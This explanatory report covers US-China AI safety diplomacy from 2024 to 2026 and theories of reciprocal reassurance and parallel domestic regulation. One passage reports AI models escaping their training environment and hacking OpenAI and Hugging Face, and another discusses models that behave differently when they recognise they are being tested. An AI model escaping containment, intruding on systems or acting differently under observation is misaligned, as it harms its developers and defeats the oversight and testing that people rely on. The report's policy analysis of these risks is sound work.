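# US-China cooperation on AI safety without a treaty: reassurance, similar rules at home and trust in each other's tests

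## What the two governments have said and agreed, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China are the two leading, and competing, powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Both face some of the same dangers from it. Criminals or terrorists may misuse it, a system may escape its operators' control, or military software may help turn an accident into a war. Cooperation on AI safety means anything the two states do, jointly or separately, to make such events less likely. No treaty between them deals with AI. From 2024 to early December 2026, their leaders and officials produced one short statement on nuclear weapons, a new dialogue and a plan for a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. There is also an understanding on military AI, which only the American side has described.

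Restraint means giving up or delaying something advantageous because of the risk it carries, and a state can exercise it without a treaty. A government can hold back first and see whether its rival does the same. It can impose rules on its own companies that resemble the rival's, with no agreement binding either government (parallel rule-writing). Or it can demand verification, refusing to hold back until it has evidence of what the rival is doing.

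### Why they compete and what they both fear

The rivalry is partly economic. In October 2025, American and Chinese delegates to a dialogue on the digital economy agreed that both countries see AI as a core source of future competitiveness, according to a document from the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026). They noted that each country has a national programme to match, "America's AI Action Plan" in the United States and the "AI Plus" initiative in China. They also agreed that AI carries systemic risks which no country can handle alone. The rivalry is also about prestige. In August 2026, President Donald Trump told technology executives that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that China was number two, according to Morung Express' *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

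The military side is harder to manage because of what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. This can continue even if neither state wants a fight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the AI talks, unintentionally illustrated the problem in a November 2026 interview that Reuters summarised in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. Seen from Beijing, an American lead in the same technology is itself a danger. Bessent also defended limits on the chips China may buy, then remarked that Chinese firms were ordering few of the permitted ones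 while they tried to build their own.

Experts on both sides keep returning to a few fears. A paper from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing first warns that, because the two powers distrust each other so deeply, one could mistake an AI-assisted cyber intrusion for a deliberate escalation. It also warns that capable models might let a small group, or even one person, cause biological harm that once required an advanced state laboratory. Another fear is "loss of control", in which an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot reliably stop it. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) records that American and Chinese experts spent part of a November 2025 meeting in Dubai working out what each side means by that phrase.

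The two countries' interests overlap more on some items in this list than on others. A terrorist with a pathogen threatens both countries, and neither government gains from an attack. Their interests overlap less on military AI, because each country is building it partly with the other in mind.

### Models, tests and tracks

Much of the diplomacy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some developers sell access to a model but keep its trained parameters, or weights, to themselves. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and test. A foreign government can check the safety of an open-weight model without asking permission, but the developer can't recall the model if it proves unsafe.

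An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it obeys an instruction to stop. Evaluations matter between governments because a warning about a dangerous model is only as reliable as the test behind it, and the rival government has to decide whether to believe the test.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 is for officials. Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a round in Beijing on 25 August 2026, at which Chinese agencies and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society. Track 2 is for private experts only, though many of them used to be officials. The Dubai meeting was Track 2, and one of its speakers was Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. Track 2 participants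 can suggest ideas that a government would not yet sign, but they cannot commit anyone, so the record that follows is almost entirely Track 1.

### From Geneva to Beijing

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in San Francisco in November 2023 and, according to a history by Fudan University in Shanghai, agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024.

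China's account of that day, which the newsletter Geopolitechs reproduced, lists the participants. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council chaired for the United States. China also sent people from its science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The US Commerce Department also took part. The list includes no defence ministry from either country. The delegations discussed the risks of AI and its global governance and announced no agreement.

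The one concrete result came six months later, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, which the Beijing organisation Concordia AI publishes, credits the Geneva round with producing this agreement. The statement covers only that decision, which neither leader had shown any wish to hand to a machine. It leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and target lists on which a president would rely. The two sides added no means of checking compliance, but because both leaders endorsed the statement, it is a firmer commitment than anything they have since agreed about AI in other weapons.

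According to Concordia AI, the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and met Xi in Busan that October, but the AI dialogue did not resume until after he visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the American summary of the Beijing summit, opens with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the autumn. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the technology issues, although the leaders had touched on AI. The agreement on AI emerged on 19 May, when a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson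 for the Chinese foreign ministry, about it. Guo said the presidents had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent ranked coming talks on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements. Both governments thus confirmed that they would talk, but neither explained what a protocol would contain. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project judged the promise of the new channels uncertain.

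### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first AI dialogue under Trump took place within trade negotiations. Teams under Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit, for the eighth round of their economic consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the talks on 21 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that on 24 September He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, called them the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The two governments had already held AI talks outside that mechanism, in Geneva more than two years earlier.

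The officials running the talks also changed. Diplomats and security officials ran them in Geneva, but tariff negotiators ran them in New York, and China's commerce ministry placed its follow-up work with Washington under the same trade mechanism. This helps because these negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, but it also exposes the AI talks to their disputes over tariffs or rare earths. The American team came to New York with a proposal for an alert system covering AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

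Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the 25th, the American government published its list of results, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI in full. The Chinese list followed the next day, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is item seven of eight, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) compares the two governments' sentences on AI and notes that China's State Council, the central government, put the same wording as Xinhua's on its website.

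| | American text | Chinese text (official English) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
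| Direct line | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing on the subject |

The sentences are otherwise so alike that the two teams very probably worked from a common draft. That makes their agreement to have a channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits more credible.

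The difference over the name comes from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound "fake". His administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human being, but the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about such a system. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders adopted the term. China's later usage counts against that claim. Xinhua's report on the leaders' next meeting, in November, used "super intelligence" only when relaying Trump's remarks, and Xi spoke of AI.

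The difference between "by" and "in" could matter more, because an October meeting would have satisfied the American "by" but not the Chinese "in". Xinhua's news story, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), moved further towards a fixed event by announcing that the "next round" would be in November. A "round" suggests a meeting of officials with an agenda, while an "exchange" might be a conversation between presidents. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency that wrote the Korea Times story, read the American phrase that way and guessed that it referred to the Trump-Xi meeting due in Shenzhen. The Chinese preposition is limited evidence, though, because Beijing issued its text in English for foreign readers.

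Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had made clear what notice each side would have to give the other. The Chinese text contains one further promise, outside the eight numbered items, that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This promise is separate from the AI channel, though a crisis that began with an AI system might end up being handled through the military line.

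American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he feared the United States would lose its lead. The Chinese government was warmer and called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Beijing risks little by welcoming the dialogue, which obliges it only to attend.

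The Associated Press found no major breakthrough in the summit. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang thought the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management was meant to make stability depend less on the two presidents' personal relations. On AI, the test of that view would be whether working-level officials met again in November.

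### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, shortly before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and their methods for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the most specific agenda either government had offered in public. Bessent also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

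Trump and Xi met on 19 November, beside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group. Guangming Online published Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, the next day under the editor's name (Xiong, 2026). In it, Xi calls on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI, and to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account records one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but on AI it includes only what each leader said. It does not mention military AI.

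The American account is quite different and comes only from Bessent. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told the television network CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip and insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

Within the same interview, however, Bessent described the understanding in two inconsistent ways. One version covers "any" military decision, while the narrower one is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would violate the first but comply with the second. "Involved" is also vague, because it covers both an officer who approves each strike and a general who signs a campaign plan and leaves the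 targets to software. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons avoided some of this ambiguity by naming a single decision and requiring human control over it.

It is unclear whether Beijing agreed to either version. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with Bessent's claim, and an omission from a Chinese readout is not a denial. But Xi's general principle falls short of a mutual commitment about weapons, and without a Chinese text nobody can hold China to one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out on 28 November that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. For now, the understanding is best treated as an American report of a conversation that is probably broadly accurate but too vague to apply.

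The two presidents disagreed on AI rules more broadly. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026). Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

Both governments had promised a "next exchange", but there seems to be no public record of a separate session of officials in November. The leaders' conversation may have been the exchange, as Yonhap had guessed and Bessent half implied in his speech of 10 November. Officials may also have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the session may have been delayed. Neither government has announced a result from the exchange, and there is no sign that anyone handed over the testing methods Bessent had mentioned.

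### Before Miami

By early December, both governments had publicly affirmed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, the existence of the dialogue and the intention to open an incident channel. Only the United States had said that the two sides had reached an understanding on military decisions and that Xi had accepted "super intelligence" as a name. It was not known whether the channel was working. On 10 November Bessent had still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The memorandum between the militaries had not appeared in either account of Shenzhen.

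Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Reuters expected them to take up the unfinished tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. Neither government has announced AI as an agenda item, though the negotiators who will settle the tariffs are also in charge of the AI talks.

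## The case for reciprocal reassurance

The two presidents could abandon most of what they have said about AI with little consequence. Some scholars of international relations think that rivals in this position should focus more on their actions than on signing agreements. In an approach usually called strategic reassurance, a state tries to convince a rival that it does not seek to exploit or attack it. The state takes a small step that the rival can see and that a hostile state would be reluctant to take, and invites a matching step. If the rival matches it, the first state can take a somewhat larger one. The idea comes from the nuclear arms race, and its early advocates disagreed about how long a state should keep holding back if its rival does not respond.

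### Holding back without trust

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) began with interests that enemies share. The United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose from a war started by a false alarm, and both were safer if neither could gain much by striking first. Those interests did not depend on good faith. Schelling even suspected that pretending to trust each other would do harm, because it would keep the two governments from seeing clearly why they should cooperate.

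He also doubted that arms control required delegations and signed texts. One side could stop doing something for as long as the other side did the same. Governments might "simply do it and dare the other side to do likewise". When he wrote, both superpowers had apparently stopped testing nuclear weapons without signing anything, presumably because each expected the other to resume if it did.

An unwritten limit has to be easy to recognise. Schelling thought the two sides in a small war were far more likely to converge on using no nuclear weapons than on a limit to their number or type. He favoured all-or-none distinctions, such as the one between land and water. By this reasoning, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons sets a better limit than the human "involvement" in major military operations that Bessent described, because it reserves a single decision for humans, whether to use the weapons.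 An outsider cannot check compliance with either limit.

The rival also has to work out why a state is holding back. Schelling imagined the United States building more missile submarines because they could survive an attack and so had no need to fire early. That would make both countries safer, but Moscow might notice only the extra missiles. A government faces the same difficulty when it restricts access to an AI model because the model is good at breaking into computer networks. The government may want to protect everyone's networks, but a rival could equally conclude that it wants to keep a weapon to itself.

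Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, turned the idea into a procedure. In a talk at Harvard, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he found some hope in the arms race, because great powers that had organised themselves to respond to each other's build-ups might respond to reductions too. His 1962 book called the procedure GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated steps that reduce tension, and an article in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes its six rules. The state announces each step in public before taking it, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy and invites a response, but the rival should not be able to predict the step before the announcement. The steps range over different fields, from science and trade to weapons, and become riskier only as the rival reciprocates. The state must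 be sincere, because Osgood thought that allies and enemies would soon recognise a sham. It must also continue for a considerable time even if the rival does not reciprocate at first.

Osgood differs from Schelling on this last rule, since Schelling's kind of restraint ends when the rival's does. Persistence gives a suspicious government time to notice what is happening and argue about it, but it also lets an exploitative one gain several times without reciprocating. Osgood guarded against this by keeping the steps modest. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard, explained in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state that takes it, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed. These requirements conflict, because a step that a state can cancel tomorrow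 exposes that state to little danger but also gives the rival little evidence of what it will be doing next year.

### How much a step should cost

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, by the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), uses a mathematical model to show when a step can convince a suspicious rival. Such a step must be a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would be less willing to perform. Sincere and insincere states engage in cheap talk equally often because they lose nothing by it. Kydd found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take more risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states will. In his model, both kinds of state lose equally when a rival exploits their restraint, but only an untrustworthy state gives up something it wanted by holding back, because only that state would rather exploit its rival than cooperate.

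In an invented example, two states each decide whether to hold back on a dangerous line of AI research or race ahead. One of them wants security and has no wish to dominate, and the numbers are the values it places on each outcome.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 4 | −3 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 1 |

This state likes mutual restraint best, but it may still race because holding back alone is its worst outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 7*p* − 3, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.8. Two states with these preferences would race each other if each thought the other had a 70 percent chance of holding back.

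Now suppose the state can first try a smaller step that leaves it no worse than 0 if the rival takes advantage. If the other values stay the same, restraint is worth 4*p* and the threshold falls to 0.5.

The rival's response to the small step is also evidence of its sincerity. A sincere rival shares this state's preferences, while an insincere one would rather exploit restraint. Suppose a sincere rival matches a step 90 percent of the time and an insincere one 30 percent, and the state initially thinks the two equally likely. A matched step then raises the state's belief that its rival is sincere from 0.5 to 0.75, because a sincere rival is three times as likely to match. A second match raises it to 0.9. If the rival had only issued a statement that both types make equally often, the belief would have stayed at 0.5.

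With these figures, the state can move from small steps to full restraint. At the start it expects a match with probability 0.6 (the average of 0.9 and 0.3), which justifies the small step but not the large one. After one match the probability rises to 0.75, which is still too low for the large step. After two it reaches 0.84, and full restraint becomes the better choice. Even if an insincere rival would never hold back on the large matter, the probability would be 0.81, just enough to justify full restraint. But trust is easier to lose than to gain here, because a single refusal after the two matches would cut the belief in the rival's sincerity from 0.9 to about 0.56.

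In Kydd's model, the first step should not be too small, because an insincere rival will match a trivial step in order to exploit the state later, when more is at stake. To see how large the step should be, suppose that an insincere state has the same values as in the table, except that it values exploiting its rival at 4 and mutual restraint at 3 rather than the reverse. Let *t* be the probability each state assigns to the other being sincere, and let *s* be the stakes of the first step as a fraction of those of the main decision. If *t* is below 0.8, sincere states take the step and insincere ones do not when *s* lies between 3*t*/(4 − 3*t*) and 3*t*/(4 − 5*t*). Below that range, an insincere state also takes the step so that it can exploit its rival later, and above it the step is too risky even for a sincere state.

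When the two types seem equally likely, the first step should carry between 60 and 100 percent of the main stakes. If each state sees only a one-in-five chance that the other is sincere, the range shrinks to between about 18 and 20 percent. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that sincere states can always find a way to reassure each other, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The range in the example does stay open, but very distrustful governments would have to get the size of the first step almost exactly right, and nobody can measure the stakes of an AI policy that precisely.

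Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the participants at random and gave each one payoffs that made them either benign or hostile. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Each player chose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds, and the stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to double them.

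Cooperation did reveal more about a player's intentions when the stakes were higher. Hostile players made more than 40 percent of the cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes, but only about 15 percent at the highest. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes, as Kydd's model predicts, but they cooperated much less than it predicts. When players had the least reason to trust each other, between 60 and 80 percent of benign pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar a round are poor stand-ins for a foreign ministry. But reassurance was easier in the laboratory in one respect, because the experimenters told each player truthfully what the other had done.

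### Steinberg and O'Hanlon on China

James Steinberg, a former US deputy secretary of state, and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, applied these ideas to China in a 2014 book. At its launch, transcribed in Brookings' *Strategic Reassurance and Resolve* (2014), Steinberg gave an example of words alone failing to reassure. Chuck Hagel, the American defence secretary, had told Asian defence ministers that his country's turn towards Asia was not an attempt to contain China. A Chinese major general replied that she had heard him but was not convinced. Steinberg added that many Americans react the same way when Beijing speaks of its peaceful rise. Even if two leaders could read each other's minds, they would not know what their successors will want, so each country prepares for the worst, which alarms the other.

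He therefore wanted steps that would make good intentions more believable and that the rival could observe. If one state began to abandon its restraint, the other had to notice soon enough to protect itself. Otherwise it would have to arm in advance. China had not tried to match the American nuclear arsenal in the 50 years since it acquired nuclear weapons, and the United States had not built missile defences to neutralise China's, although no treaty prevented it. China has since expanded its arsenal considerably. Outside researchers spotted new missile silos in satellite images in 2021, while China was still building them, so in this case the warning came early.

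Two years later O'Hanlon and Steinberg (2016), in *A Glass Half Full*, described two general tools, transparency and resilience. Transparency reduces the fear that secrecy creates. Resilience lets a state that has misjudged its rival absorb the surprise without a fatal loss. In the example above, if better network defences raised the −3 to −1, the state would need to be only 67 percent confident of its rival's restraint, down from 80. Steinberg and O'Hanlon also insisted on resolve, which means each country making clear what it will fight for, because a rival that mistakes reassurance for weakness may take a risk it would otherwise avoid.

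Their recommendations included advance notice of major tests of advanced weapons, military hotlines, joint investigation of cyberattacks on civilian targets and a promise not to attack civilian infrastructure. The results by 2016 were uneven. The Pentagon had dropped the name "Air-Sea Battle", which Chinese listeners took as code for containment, along with some of that war-fighting concept's more threatening ideas. The two navies had reached an understanding on safe encounters at sea. But China had not slowed its military spending as the two men had hoped, and by one estimate its budget rose from $115 billion in 2013 to $145 billion in 2015. Progress on restraint in space was also slow. The suggestions that required little sacrifice had generally done better than those that required more, which is worrying for a theory that sacrifice is what makes reassurance convincing. The Toda Peace Institute's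 *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* still expresses hope that such efforts could gradually reduce each country's perception that the other means it harm.

### Steps for AI

Several American specialists now recommend early steps on AI that fit this approach, though they do not all present them as reassurance. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" at an October 2026 discussion, which the state-run China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents that worry them, some of it already public, and build from there. They would skip the long negotiation over what each must disclose.

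There was plenty of public material to start with. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), by Dylan Welch, lists AI systems that acted outside the limits of their tests that summer. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. The list also includes Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Welch expected little from the September summit but wanted the two governments to build channels before they needed them.

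At the same event as Chan, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on problems that worry both countries, including how to test a system that may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and how to build "sandboxes", or sealed test environments, that can contain a capable model. Sheehan thought these exchanges could improve safety without binding either side to hold back. In the near term, he expected at best something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. Bessent later told an American audience that he expected the governments to exchange testing practices, so officials and outside experts want much the same thing here.

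Beijing has publicly stated broad aims more than specific steps. In September Xi called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, and in Shenzhen he added that AI must remain under human control. Chinese specialists have discussed loss of control with Americans in unofficial meetings, but Chan stressed that the official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. If Chan is right, detailed Chinese proposals are more likely to come after government approval than before it.

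The older theory suggests further steps. A government could declare limits on its military use of AI, the equivalent of Schelling's unwritten limits in war. It could give notice when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, as Steinberg and O'Hanlon wanted for weapons tests. Or it could have developers publish safety plans describing which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The greatest sacrifice would be to slow the development of frontier models. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for pacing it so that safety research can catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agree. Trump has rejected the idea, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

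| Step | What it would cost | What the rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on incidents | Almost nothing if the incident is already public. If it is secret, embarrassment and clues to weak points | What it receives, but not what the other side withholds |
| Exchanging methods of testing and containment | Some know-how, which might also help the rival build better systems | The methods themselves, which its own experts can try |
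| Notice of dangerous test results | Reveals what a model can do and may prompt the rival to copy it | The notice, but not the tests that go unreported |
| Declared limits on military use | Speed in combat if the state keeps its word, very little if it does not | The declaration, but hardly the software or the orders |
| Published safety plans | Mainly a burden on companies, which critics can then hold to their promises | The text, and some of the results where the model is open-weight |
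| Slowing frontier development | Possibly the lead in the race | Very little from outside |

Chan's starting point, discussing newspaper reports, requires almost nothing of either government, so it is easy to accept but does not show whether either is sincere. An insincere government would discuss the reports as readily as a sincere one. Evidence of sincerity would come later, when one side reported an incident that the other could not have known about. Such a report might expose a flaw in that side's own systems, so a government planning to exploit the exchange would be less willing to make it.

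Attending the talks is also poor evidence of good intentions. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, who supported the dialogue because it shows Washington where China is going. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This may be a good reason for Washington to attend, but a Chinese official who reads it learns that a rival with hostile aims would attend too.

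### Whether a rival would notice

The main objection to reassurance in AI is that restraint is hard to see and easy to reverse. A rival notified of a missile test can check the notice against its own sensors, but a dangerous result in an AI test may exist only on a company's servers. A data centre that has stopped training one model can start training another and look much the same from outside. A government can also abandon a delay within hours, long before its rival notices. Such restraint fails Steinberg's requirement that the other side should see a change in time to react.

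Reassurance works much more slowly when an insincere rival can fake a match without being caught. In the earlier example, such a rival matched a step 30 percent of the time. Suppose instead that faking lets it appear to match 80 percent of the time. The first matched step then raises the state's belief in its rival's sincerity from 0.5 to only 0.53. The state would need nineteen such steps to reach 0.9, instead of two, and the policy would lose political support long before then.

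James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, raised a related doubt at the October event. He said arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. But principles offer little reassurance unless somebody can tell when a government breaks them.

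Advocates of reassurance can answer that some steps are public or slow to undo. A government cannot take back a warning it has delivered or a testing method the rival's engineers have learned. Critics can see when a company abandons a published safety plan, and foreign experts can check some of a developer's promises if it releases its model's weights. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights and most of their American competitors do not, so Washington can currently check more of these promises than Beijing can.

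This reply is sound, but it applies better to sharing information than to slowing down. Most of the steps that a rival can see and a state cannot undo are disclosures. They can show that a government takes accidents and terrorism seriously, and perhaps that it will admit a failure. But they are little evidence that it would give up a lead in cyberattack or military AI, because a state can warn its rival about an escaped model and still keep racing. To support that kind of restraint, reassurance would have to be combined with some way of checking what happens inside data centres.

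The weaker claim, that small steps can make accidents less dangerous, remains plausible and requires less trust. A country that learns to contain its models benefits even if its rival is insincere, and it is also safer if the rival gets better at containing its own. Sheehan hoped the November round of talks would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Chan considered both feasible.

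## The case for writing similar rules at home

A government that wants safer AI at home can regulate it without waiting for reassurance from a rival. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a policy based on this idea, called "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep advancing the technology while reducing its risks for its own security. Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that the most important decisions will be made within each country.

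If both governments then settle on similar rules, those rules could achieve much of what a treaty would. A developer in either country would have to test a new model for, say, the ability to help a terrorist design a pathogen, even though neither government had promised the other anything. Such rules might even be more durable than a bargain. Schelling's unwritten limits last only while both sides observe them, but a government that dropped a rule against dangerous models to punish its rival would endanger its own citizens first.

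### How far self-interest goes

A government acting only in its own interest may reject a rule that would benefit both countries, because some of the damage from an AI accident falls on other countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule requiring tests before release would save each country that adopts it $5 billion a year in expected damage at home and save its rival $3 billion. If the rule costs the adopting country $4 billion a year in delay and staff, each government should adopt it whatever the other does. If it costs $6 billion, neither will adopt it alone, because it would lose $1 billion. Yet if both adopted it, each would gain $2 billion, because each would also get $3 billion from the other's rule. In this example, a treaty would help only with rules that cost between $5 billion and $8 billion.

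Competition widens that range. If a country that tests alone also loses $2 billion of business to a faster rival, the range starts at $3 billion and includes even the $4 billion rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents this worry in American politics, where leaders hesitate to impose strict limits at home unless adversaries accept comparable ones. It also describes a similar pressure in Beijing, so both governments could want a rule and still wait for each other to adopt it.

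Sheehan's proposal partly answers this, because talks can make a rule cheaper. If American engineers find a quicker way to test for a dangerous ability and Chinese engineers copy it, the $4 billion rule may cost only $2 billion, and each country would then adopt it even if it had to act alone and lose business to its rival. Some testing methods also help a developer build the ability being tested, so Sheehan would share only those that improve safety much more than capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

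Talks would also show each government what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume that it has none, and will be more reluctant to slow down to put their own in place. Sheehan thinks American officials can tell from a detailed conversation whether a Chinese official's colleagues have thought hard about a risk, though he doesn't expect them to believe an official who just says that Beijing takes it "very seriously". He would also refuse to loosen limits on chip exports in return for safety promises, because a government that regulates as a favour to another will do it half-heartedly.

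### American rules

The binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incidents it lists are those in which a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

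California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days and bars them from punishing employees who warn of serious danger. Penalties reach $1 million, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies the same revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it allows only 72 hours for incident reports and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state law does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

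California's and New York's AI laws rely on company disclosures and do not make companies wait for official approval before releasing a model, which is probably why they passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed while more moderate ones became law, and that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state's.

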